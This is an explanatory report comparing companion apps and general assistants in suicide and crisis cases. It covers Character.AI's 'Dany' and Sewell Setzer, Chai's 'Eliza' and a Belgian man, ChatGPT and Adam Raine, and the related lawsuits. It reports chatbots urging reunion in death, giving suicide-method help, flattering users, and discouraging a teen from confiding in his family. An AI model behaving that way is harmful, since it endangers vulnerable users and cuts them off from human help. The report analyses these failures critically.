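# Companion Apps and General Assistants in Suicide and Crisis Cases: Do Their Harmful Behaviors Differ in Kind?

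## What separates a companion app from a general assistant, and which cases are compared?

A companion app, such as Replika, Character.AI or Chai, is a chatbot built and sold to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. A general assistant is a chatbot built for many tasks, such as homework, writing and advice. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since 2021, relatives, journalists, lawyers and an English judge have linked conversations with both kinds of chatbot to suicides, one killing and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

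It is disputed whether companion apps and general assistants fail people in crisis in different ways or in the same ways to different degrees. The question is hard to settle partly because the products share much of their technology.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Companion apps and general assistants both run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. To write a reply, the software feeds the model a passage of text, adds one of the likelier tokens to it, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The reply therefore depends on the model, whose internal numbers stay fixed after training, and on the passage, which changes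 with every message.

That passage holds much more than the user's latest message. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees. The company may use it to require short answers, rule out certain subjects or describe a persona, a character with a name and personality for the chatbot to play. The conversation so far comes next, including both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If the system prompt describes a devoted girlfriend, the most likely continuations are the ones a devoted girlfriend would write, in a crisis as much as in small talk. When the user also speaks as if the fiction were true, the conversation is role-play.

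Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Some models from 2021 could take in about 1,500 words, while recent ones can take in whole books. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software drops or condenses the oldest messages, which can include a user's early mention of suicidal thoughts. A large window also has a drawback, because as the conversation makes up more of the text the model reads, its established tone may affect the replies more than the instructions at the top do.

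With stored memory, the software saves notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. This does not change the model itself, but to the user, the software seems to remember a bereavement or a quarrel from last month.

Companies also train models on user preferences by showing people alternative replies, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to make the preferred sort more likely. People tend to like agreement, so this training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. Sycophancy is a nuisance in most conversations, but it is dangerous when the user believes that his family is plotting against him or that he would be better off dead. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test that points to a related bias. Researchers gave chatbots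 a suicidal patient's words and several possible answers to grade, and the chatbots overrated the answers that sounded warm, including some that suicide experts considered clinically inappropriate.

### Where the products differ, and where they overlap

A companion app is designed to build a relationship with its user. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika users choose their companion's name, appearance and type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner, and that the app adds voice calls and a memory that keeps the relationship going between conversations. Character.AI's makers have advertised "AI that feels alive", according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group critical of the company. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool for tasks and, Manoli and colleagues note, cautions against relying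 on it emotionally.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) observes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, and distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the configurations that serve it. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) suggests that little reconfiguring is needed, because its experiment shows that one model can adopt either manner on request. GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model, wrote two versions of a chat with a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one version the chatbot spoke as a friend who cared and would always be there. In the other it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among 284 children aged 11 to 15, the friendly version scored 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the plainer one 2.83. The children only read these chats, and the subject was an everyday slight, so the result does not carry over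 to a suicidal crisis.

People also use the two kinds of app in overlapping ways. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked sixteen roles for the chatbot, with 16 as the top rank. The main roles were what the marketing would suggest: "friend" averaged 13.02 for Replika and 7.21 for ChatGPT, while "assistant" led for ChatGPT at 14.21. But Replika users gave "assistant" and "partner" the same average rank, 10.03, and both groups ranked "advisor" high. Earlier studies that the team cites found that about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users turned to it for practical purposes. The two groups of users had similar personalities, although the Replika users reported more depression.

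People's stated reasons for using a chatbot don't reliably show how they use it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason, yet 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. User demand can also lead a company to make an assistant more like a companion. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for a time and began making its successor, GPT-5, warmer.

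This overlap has led some researchers to define companions by use. Kim and colleagues count ChatGPT as a companion whenever young people share their feelings with it or role-play. Zuromski and colleagues sort products by design, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as general assistants and Character.AI and Replika as companions. Design is the better basis for comparing products. Under a definition by use, ChatGPT would become a companion as soon as a distressed user confided in it, so almost every crisis would count as a companion case.

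Bereaved families describe companion apps and general assistants in nearly the same terms. Megan Garcia (2025), whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died after months on Character.AI, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that chatbot makers had built in human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a memory that profiles the child. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, allege the same three features in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI. The similarity may come partly from shared drafting rather than independent agreement. Lawyers for seven other ChatGPT plaintiffs used the Raine complaint's wording almost unchanged in a memorandum that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Two of the three firms named on that memorandum, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, also represent Setzer's parents.

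### The five central cases

The evidence about the best-documented cases is very uneven. Jaswant Singh Chail's is the only one of the five in which a judge has weighed the evidence and made findings. Chail pleaded guilty, and the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before sentencing him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) quotes from Chail's Replika messages.

No comparable record exists for "Pierre", a Belgian whose real name is not public. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) is based on an interview with his widow and the newspaper's reading of the chats she found after his death. It describes the chatbot, a character named Eliza on the Chai app, as using ChatGPT technology. But Belga's *'We will live as one in heaven'* identifies the model as GPT-J, an open-source alternative to an earlier OpenAI model, so the case belongs with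 the companion apps in both technology and marketing.

The other three cases rest mainly on lawsuits, in which plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote in order to win. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge in Setzer's case removed only one claim. In a ruling at that stage, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so the allegations will not go to trial.

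The Raine suit is still open, as is one by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court joined both with ten other suits over ChatGPT. By August the judge had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Soelberg's estate has filed a separate federal suit, which a judge allowed to proceed in April, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

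Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that Soelberg posted hours of video of his chats, but that the public portion contains no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The Adams estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the full chat history.

| Case | Product | User's age | Length of use | Outcome | Type of record |
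|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, 2021 | Replika | 19 | 23 days | Police arrested him, armed, in the grounds of Windsor Castle; nine years' custody, starting in hospital | Judge's findings, with extracts from the chats |
| "Pierre", 2023 | Chai | 30s | Six weeks | Died by suicide | Newspaper report from his widow's account and the saved chats |
| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Character.AI | 14 | About ten months | Died by suicide | Mother's lawsuit, settled before trial |
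| Adam Raine, 2025 | ChatGPT | 16 | About seven months | Died by suicide | Parents' lawsuit, still open |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | ChatGPT | 56 | Months; exact start unclear | Killed his mother and himself | Lawsuits, still open, and videos he posted of his chats |

Five cases cannot show how often either kind of product fails. They became known because they ended so badly, and the products have very different numbers of users. Replika had just over 30 million users by August 2024, according to Manoli and colleagues, while OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT a year later. The companion cases are also older, so a difference between Chai in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025 could reflect two more years of model development as easily as the type of product.

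### Five behaviors and three tests

The comparison covers five behaviors, each of which someone has alleged or documented in at least one of these cases:

- romantic encouragement, which is talk of love or reunion that makes death seem a way to be with the chatbot;
- method assistance, which is information or practical help that brings a suicide plan closer to completion;
- delusion validation, meaning replies that treat a user's false and fixed belief as true or reasonable;
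- separation from other people, meaning replies that present the chatbot as closer or more trustworthy than family and friends, or that discourage the user from confiding in them;
- missing crisis referral, which is a failure to direct a user at risk to a helpline, a clinician or a trusted person.

Sycophancy is not on the list because it is a tendency of the model and may cause several of these behaviors.

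Two products' harmful behaviors differ in kind if different behaviors occur or if the behaviors have different causes. A difference in frequency alone is not enough. Three tests help identify a difference in kind.

One clear counterexample is enough to show that a behavior is not limited to one type of product. Showing that it is limited to one type is much harder, because a handful of cases can easily miss a common behavior. If half of all crisis conversations with assistants contained some behavior, two cases picked at random would still both lack it one time in four. On this question, this report therefore gives more weight to later cases, simulated crises and logs of real conversations than to the original five cases.

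The same failure can have different causes. A companion app might omit a crisis referral because it is playing a lover and reciting a helpline number would break character. An assistant might omit one because the user's warning came weeks earlier and has dropped out of the context window. Zuromski and colleagues report that companion chatbots provide fewer referrals than general-purpose ones in adolescent crisis scenarios, which on its own is a difference of degree. They suggest the likely reason is a design that puts engagement and emotional connection first. If they are right, the difference is partly one of kind, but this explanation is an inference and is harder to establish than the number of referrals.

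One test of whether two harmful behaviors differ in kind is whether they need different remedies. A ban on romantic personas for minors would not stop an assistant from helping a user plan a suicide. A requirement to drop any role-play and refer the user to help at the first sign of suicidal intent could apply to both kinds of product. The remedy usually follows from the cause, but the same cause can require different remedies in different products. If a persona leads to romantic encouragement on both, an assistant's maker can remove the persona without losing much, while a companion app's maker would be removing the main thing it sells.

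The tests apply to each behavior separately, so the results may vary by behavior. For example, romantic encouragement could differ in kind, while failure to refer users to crisis services differs only in degree.

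## Did companion characters encourage suicide through romance?

Sewell Setzer and "Pierre" each fell in love with a character on a companion app, and each wrote to it about being together shortly before he died by suicide. The published messages support the claim that both characters encouraged suicide through romance, though the evidence is stronger in Pierre's case. Setzer's chatbot tried to dissuade him when he spoke openly of suicide but welcomed him when he spoke of coming home. Pierre's chatbot asked him directly about dying and about joining it.

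### Sewell Setzer and "Dany"

Setzer, who lived in Orlando, Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He tried chatbots playing a teacher and several therapists, but by the summer he was talking almost daily to one playing Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. He called the chatbot "Dany". Character.AI told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who reported on the case in October 2024, that another user had created the character without the rights holders' permission.

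*A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a New York Times Magazine article that the family's lawyers later reposted, gives the fullest published reading of the chats. It describes a relationship that was romantic and often sexual. Setzer told the chatbot that he could not imagine life without it, and it answered that it felt perfect joy. He then swore that it would be his only love. Meanwhile, he quit basketball, fell asleep in class and began to get demerits. His mother's lawyers add, in the complaint that opened *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), that he paid for a subscription with his snack money and that a therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and advised him to spend less time on social media.

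The lawyers treat the app as the source of his illness. His mother told Roose that he had never had serious mental health problems before, which fits that account. But the same events could also have happened if he was becoming depressed for other reasons and turned to the app for relief.

Setzer raised suicide with more than one character. Barron reports that in September 2023 he told a therapist character that he might kill himself. The character asked him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He replied that it did not understand. This exchange qualifies his mother's claim to the Senate, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), that the chatbot never told her son that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a human who could help. Her claim may well be true of Dany, but a different character on the same app did point him to other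 people. If the company ran both characters on the same model, as seems likely, the difference may come from their personas, since a therapist in a story would refer a patient to a hotline while a lover would plead.

That winter, Setzer wrote to the chatbot, Dany, that he sometimes thought about killing himself. Roose quotes its reply that it would not let him hurt himself or leave, and that "I would die if I lost you." Setzer suggested that they could die together. Dany did try to dissuade him, but the reason it gave him to live was that it needed him, and neither Roose nor Barron reports that it mentioned anyone else who might help.

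Garcia's lawyers quote a different part of what appears to be the same conversation. The chatbot asked Setzer whether he had a plan, and he said he was considering something but doubted it would work. According to the complaint, the chatbot replied that this was not a reason not to go through with it. This is the only public message in which Dany seems to push him toward suicide after he had mentioned it. Barron reports that the plan he described belonged to the medieval world of the series, so the reply may have been a line in a scene, but it was still dangerous to send to a boy who had just said he hated himself.

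The lawyers also allege that the chatbot brought up suicide "over and over". An account on the website of Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studies people's attachments to machines, describes the chatbot's questions more favorably, as ones a psychotherapist might ask a patient in crisis, and adds that the chatbot implied it would act to stop him. Clinicians ask about suicide plans to judge how urgently to intervene, but the chatbot had no way of acting on the answer.

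Setzer also wrote about death indirectly, or in words that seem in hindsight to refer to it. In late 2023 he began writing about coming home to Dany, and the chatbot urged him to get there as quickly as possible. Barron finds that, across the chats, the chatbot consistently tried to dissuade Setzer when he typed "kill" or "suicide", but urged him on when he wrote that he was trying to get to Dany and would see her soon.

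On February 23, 2024, after more trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany, and that he would "shift" to Westeros, the world of the series. Some people online use the word for moving one's consciousness into a fictional world. On February 28 he found the phone and promised Dany he would come home, and the chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come right now, it answered, "please do". He took his own life moments later.

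The public record of these chats has gaps. The complaint quotes only the messages Setzer's mother's lawyers chose, and they could recover only some of his conversations. Character.AI also let users rewrite a chatbot's replies. The company told Roose that some of Dany's more sexual and graphic messages had been edited, presumably by Setzer, although most of the messages he received had not. At least one message from his last minutes remains sealed. The family's lawyers called it their most significant evidence that the chats caused his death, but the company claimed confidentiality, and Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words.

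### The lawsuit

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Google had once employed both founders, supplied the company with computing power and later licensed its model. The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, which users have a right to receive whether or not a person composed them. Futurism quotes them as arguing that this protection extends to "speech allegedly resulting in suicide". They compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech. They also argued that product liability law doesn't cover the app because it is a service, and that they had no special relationship with Setzer that would create a duty to protect him.

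Precedent favored the defendants. Barron recounts earlier suits, all unsuccessful, in which parents blamed a death on an Ozzy Osbourne song, Dungeons & Dragons or the video game Mortal Kombat.

Judge Anne Conway nevertheless let every claim but one proceed in May 2025. In her order, which Garcia attached to her testimony, she agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because the defendants had compared it with other media without explaining why words strung together by a model are expressive. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. She also found that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, which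 was enough to support a legal duty. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, criticizes her First Amendment analysis as cursory.

Her distinction between design and expression could affect how a court treats romantic encouragement. The words "please do", taken alone, look like expression, but offering a 14-year-old a character that plays a lover, with nothing to interrupt the role-play when he is in danger, looks more like design. A jury might have had to decide whether that design contributed to his death, but the parties settled in January 2026, ten months before the scheduled trial. No court has tested whether the published messages are representative or what effect they had.

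### "Pierre" and "Eliza"

Pierre was a health researcher with a wife and two young children. The first signs of his distress appeared about two years before his death, La Libre reports, long before he used the Chai app. Disappointed with his research, he set aside his doctorate for a time and began to read about climate change, which became an obsession. He lost hope that people could solve the problem, put his faith in technology and in God, and withdrew from his family. His wife told the newspaper that he went through an especially difficult period about a year before his death and she urged him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment, and told him he was "an original". Another psychiatrist saw him from time to time.

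He then spent six weeks talking with Eliza. His wife knew it was a chatbot and did not worry at first. La Libre's journalists found that Eliza almost always agreed with his reasoning and never contradicted him. The chats began as a rational discussion of overpopulation and the limits of economic growth, then became personal. When he asked whether he loved his wife more than Eliza, it answered, "I feel that you love me more than her". It promised to stay with him forever and wrote that they would live together, as one person, in paradise.

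At some point Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. The newspaper does not print Eliza's answer, which is perhaps the most important gap in the Belgian record. In what the newspaper describes as the last exchange, the chatbot asked Pierre why, if he had wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. After referring to an earlier attempt, it asked whether he still wanted to join it. He said he did and asked it to hug him, and it agreed.

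His widow is convinced he would be alive if he had never talked to Eliza, and according to La Libre, the psychiatrist who occasionally saw him felt the same. Their opinion deserves some weight because they knew him. But neither can know what he would have done without the app, and his earlier history makes it hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

The exact wording also calls for caution, because La Libre chose a few lines from six weeks of conversation and English readers know them in translation. La Libre reports that when Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza answered that they were dead. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), which relies on La Libre for the logs, reports this reply without the worry that prompted it. Eliza's reply might have been a false claim about the present or part of an imagined future, and the excerpt is too short to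 tell which.

Within days of the case's publication, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalization met the family and, according to The Brussels Times, called the death a serious precedent. Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the company had "worked around the clock" to add a helpful text beneath the chat whenever a user discussed something unsafe. He supplied an image in which a character answered a question about suicide with a hotline. The other co-founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame the developers of the open-source model on which Chai had built its own. He said that Chai had done all the tuning that made the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging". That tuning included training on human feedback, which can produce sycophancy. Excessive sycophancy from this training could explain the chatbot's near-total agreement with a despairing man, although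 nobody outside Chai has shown that the training had this effect.

Vice's reporters then tested the updated app and found that it still gave information about suicide methods. Their article is inconsistent about how much prompting this took, describing "very little prompting" in one place and an explicit request for help in another. Method assistance, which the Raines allege against ChatGPT, therefore also occurred on a companion app in 2023. It may have occurred in Pierre's chats too. Vice quotes a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven who told the newspaper Le Soir that the conversation history included concrete exchanges about the means of suicide. La Libre's excerpts include no such exchanges, so the claim rests on the researcher's description.

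### How romance could lead toward death

In both sets of messages, a declared bond, jealousy of real people and talk of reunion built on one another, and nothing interrupted them.

The bond formed first, as each chatbot declared love and was available at any hour. A model that has written one declaration of love tends to write more. The bond is harmless in itself and can even protect the user. In one exchange that Judge Conway quotes, the relationship was one of Setzer's reasons to stay alive. He told Dany that he would "keep living and trying to get back to you" and asked it not to hurt itself either.

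Both chatbots also presented themselves as rivals to real people. In the same exchange, Dany asked Setzer to stay loyal and to turn away other women. Eliza claimed that Pierre loved her more than his wife. It is unclear whether the companies intended this. Chai offered a character called "possessive girlfriend", but a model trained on love stories can also reproduce their jealousy without being instructed to. The danger is that a user who accepts the rivalry has fewer people to confide in, though it is hard to show that this happened here. Pierre had withdrawn from his family before he met Eliza, and Setzer had other reasons to hide a sexual relationship with a chatbot from his parents. Still, Setzer wrote in his journal that Dany loved only him and was waiting for him, which suggests that he took the exclusivity seriously.

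A user who loves a chatbot has nowhere to go to be with it. In both cases the user had a place from a story, Westeros for Setzer and paradise for Pierre. Death could then seem like the way to begin a relationship. (Jaswant Singh Chail also hoped to be reunited with his Replika chatbot after death.) The two cases differ in who connected death with being together. Eliza itself wrote of paradise and asked Pierre whether he still wanted to join it. Setzer seems to have come up with most of the idea himself. Tech Justice Law states that the system steered him back to the idea of "shifting" dimensions, but Barron quotes the word only from his journal. In the published chats, Dany asks him to come home but doesn't describe death as the way there.

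In the published excerpts, neither chatbot broke character to tell the user that it was a program and that nobody would be waiting for him. Character.AI did display a notice with every chat that everything characters say is made up, but users can easily stop noticing a message that stays the same whatever the conversation is about. By October 2024 the app had begun to show some users a pop-up message with a hotline when they typed certain words, but Roose reports that the feature was not active when Setzer died. Even after it was introduced, Roose had similar conversations about depression and self-harm without triggering a pop-up.

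Chai claimed 5 million users when Pierre died, and Character.AI claimed more than 20 million in 2024. Most of these users presumably were not harmed in this way. But the two cases show how talk that is harmless in most conversations could become dangerous for a user who already wanted to die.

### Was "come home" only role-play?

The last messages from Dany also have a more innocent explanation. Setzer and the chatbot had been acting out a love story about two separated people. In such a story, a man writes that he is coming home and the woman who loves him tells him to hurry. On this reading, the model took the words literally as it continued the scene and did not detect the second meaning they had for Setzer.

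Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The chatbot tried to dissuade him when he named suicide, which would be odd if it generally tended to urge him toward death. It had asked him to come home months earlier, and that conversation had drifted back into romance. In the exchange that Judge Conway quotes, he wrote about getting back to Dany as a promise to stay alive, so the same words had carried a safe meaning earlier in the relationship. The main evidence against it is the reply about not going through with the plan, along with the sealed message, which could show that his meaning was plainer than the public excerpts suggest.

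In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), the philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe, like reading a novel, except that the user and the chatbot write the story together. Readers cannot change what is true in a novel, but in a chat either side can add a fact to the story, such as a home where the lovers will meet, and the other will usually go along with it. Users can know that the character is unreal and still have strong feelings about it.

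Roose writes that Setzer knew Dany was not a real person, while his mother's lawyers allege that he lacked the maturity to understand this. Judging by the journal, a third possibility is that he knew Dany was a character in a story and came to believe that he could enter the story. If so, a reminder that the chatbot was not human would have done little to change his belief, and he would have needed to hear that dying would not take him into the story.

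If the system failed to recognize what Setzer meant, that failure was foreseeable. Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had worked at Google on Meena, an earlier chatbot. A former member of that project told Barron that it was easy to make the model respond well when a user spoke explicitly of suicide, but much harder when the user spoke in metaphors, as depressed people often do. The project's head of safety wrote a memo on how the model should handle suicidal users, then left with the two founders to join Character.AI. In Setzer's chats, Dany resisted the explicit words but welcomed the euphemism, which is close to the pattern the Google team had worried about.

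Such a meaning is hard to recognize because many people write "I'm coming home" in romantic role-play, and very few of them are in danger. A filter that reacted to the phrase alone would constantly interrupt harmless stories. The phrase is alarming only in light of what the user has said before. Setzer had told Dany about his suicidal thoughts earlier in the winter, but those messages may no longer have been in the model's input. He had also told a different character in September, but a disclosure to one character does not ordinarily appear in a conversation with another. To catch the meaning, the company would have needed to track the user's risk across conversations, outside the role-play. Voinea and colleagues argue that companies are morally responsible for this sort of harm even though they cannot fully control what a chatbot writes, because they can monitor its use and change it after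 release.

A misread euphemism cannot explain Eliza's last messages. The chatbot wrote about dying in plain words, asked why Pierre had waited, and asked in the same conversation whether he still wanted to join it. A system that recognized explicit talk of suicide, as Dany's usually did, would have had the cues it needed. Eliza failed because it was disposed to write such messages and nothing checked them.

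The two explanations lead to different conclusions about companion apps. One would expect an open invitation to join a chatbot in death mainly from a character built to be loved, and a company could address it by changing what its characters are allowed to say about death and reunion. A general assistant could also miss a veiled farewell, and better detection of risk would help both kinds of product. Romance still contributes to the second failure because it makes the farewell ambiguous. Setzer's message about coming home was ordinary dialogue on a companion app, but the same message to a homework assistant would be strange enough to prompt a question.

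## How did ChatGPT come to discuss suicide methods with Adam Raine, and was the length of the conversation to blame?

Adam Raine's messages to ChatGPT were much more explicit than Setzer's talk of coming home. His parents' lawyers quote the 16-year-old Californian telling ChatGPT that he meant to kill himself, and they allege that over about three months it gave him information about how to do so. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death but has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer, a pattern known as long-conversation drift.

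Drift could explain some of what ChatGPT wrote, but the public record doesn't establish that it did. A long conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to fail, and Raine's questions became more dangerous over time.

### From homework to suicide methods

Jay Edelson and other lawyers for Matthew and Maria Raine filed the *Complaint* (2025) on August 26, 2025, and amended it that October. Both versions give the same chronology and quote chats that the parents found on their son's devices after his death.

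Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He also asked about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that fall he asked why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, it calmed him to know he could kill himself. In the quoted reply, ChatGPT told him that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in the same thought, but did not suggest that he talk to anyone else.

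The lawyers allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving Raine detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. In one exchange in March, it first withheld an answer and offered crisis resources, then answered one message later. He told it about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. It discussed the technical details with him after one attempt, but after another it warned that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention.

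The *First Amended Complaint* also quotes replies that presented ChatGPT as a better confidant than his family. When Raine said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, while it had seen everything. In late March he tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and she said nothing. A few days later, after he described a difficult talk with her, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

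That last exchange is probably the most damaging in the case, because Raine had described a way of being rescued. In the same conversation ChatGPT offered to help him work out whom he could safely tell, so it did not rule out other people altogether. But if the extracts are accurate, they show that a general assistant can separate a user from his family while acting as a friend and confidant rather than a lover. Dany and Eliza made a similar claim to come first, but as romantic partners.

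In April ChatGPT discussed his plans approvingly and, on April 10, offered to help him write a letter to his parents. (The lawyers date this offer to five days before his death in their introduction, but to one day before in their detailed chronology.) Early on April 11 it gave him technical feedback on his preparations and continued after he told it what they were for. Its last reply, sent a few hours before he died, also asked him to talk before doing anything final.

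Most of these replies cannot have come from misreading a euphemism. In March, ChatGPT had itself described what Raine told it as active suicidal ideation, the clinical term for suicidal thoughts that involve some intention or plan to act. It could label the risk correctly, but nothing in the system ensured that it would then reply safely, in that conversation or in later ones.

### The counts from OpenAI's moderation system

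OpenAI runs separate moderation software that scores messages and uploaded images for the probability that they involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the Raines' lawyers, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. They report that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also report that it gave the photograph he uploaded in the last conversation a self-harm score of zero.

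The figure of 1,275 is a poor measure of how much harm ChatGPT's replies did. It counts uses of the word "suicide", which can also appear in a reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline, so referring Raine to help more often would have raised the count. ChatGPT's replies also tend to be longer than the messages they answer, which gives the word more chances to appear.

The rise in flags is also ambiguous. According to the lawyers, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold. If a few dozen means about 30, total use also rose about tenfold, and the share of messages about self-harm hardly changed. But elsewhere the lawyers describe 300 as a single day's total, so his average use may have grown less and the share may have risen. Either way, the flags mostly show what he and ChatGPT were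 discussing, not which replies were unsafe.

The counts better support a narrower complaint, that OpenAI had the information to intervene but had built nothing to act on it. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and once refused to make Raine a picture of a famous person. One flagged message would be a poor reason to end a conversation, since a false alarm could cut off someone who needs to talk. Dozens of flags over several weeks are a much stronger signal, especially if, as the lawyers allege, ChatGPT's memory recorded that the user was 16. A person could have reviewed the account while the conversation continued.

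### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using the service for self-harm. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check the count or see the context of each referral.

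The family's own extracts partly support both of OpenAI's main factual claims. On April 10, Raine told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The family's lawyers also acknowledge that ChatGPT suggested he reach out for help when he said he would kill himself that night, but they object that it then carried on as before.

A chat history can easily contain both more than 100 referrals and many harmful replies, since a single reply can include both a hotline number and information about a method. A good reply also doesn't undo a bad one given later, particularly if the user has learned to skip the hotline information. And 100 is a small number compared with Raine's total use, which exceeded 300 messages on some days.

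If ChatGPT made 100 referrals, each in answer to a different flagged message, then 277 of the 377 messages flagged by moderation received none. If only the 181 messages that scored above 50% called for a referral, the same 100 would have covered more than half of them. Neither estimate is firm, because the lawyers do not say how many of the flagged messages were Raine's and how many were ChatGPT's. On either estimate, though, ChatGPT's referrals were frequent but unreliable. The case is therefore a poor example of missing crisis referral. The more serious allegation is method assistance, which a referral does not cancel.

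Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, as Pierre's history does in the Belgian case, but they do not settle whether ChatGPT contributed. Practical information may make a particular difference to someone who has thought about suicide for years without acting. The argument from the terms of use, whatever its legal force, seems weaker as an explanation of what went wrong, because OpenAI had anticipated in its own rules for the model that suicidal users would ask about methods.

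No trial has tested either side's account. According to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported joining the Raines' suit with the other ChatGPT cases, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge could take over the joint proceedings, and until then it barred motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints. By a hearing on July 24 there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The litigation was still under way on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families from as far away as Lebanon bringing claims in California.

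### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on suicide?

The amended complaint added a new argument about why ChatGPT behaved as it did. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI twice weakened its protections through the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. They say it did so first in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Raine used, and again in February 2025, two months before he died. They say OpenAI replaced a rule that required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide with one that required it to keep talking.

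The published rules support part of this.

| Rules | Requests for help with self-harm | Conversations with a distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines, as the Raines' lawyers quote them | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | The quoted passage has no separate instruction |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm; a question about methods should get a refusal | Let the user feel heard, encourage support, give crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
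| Model Spec, February 2025 | Same ban and same refusal, now with advice to seek immediate help if danger is imminent | Much the same, but "never" change or quit the conversation |

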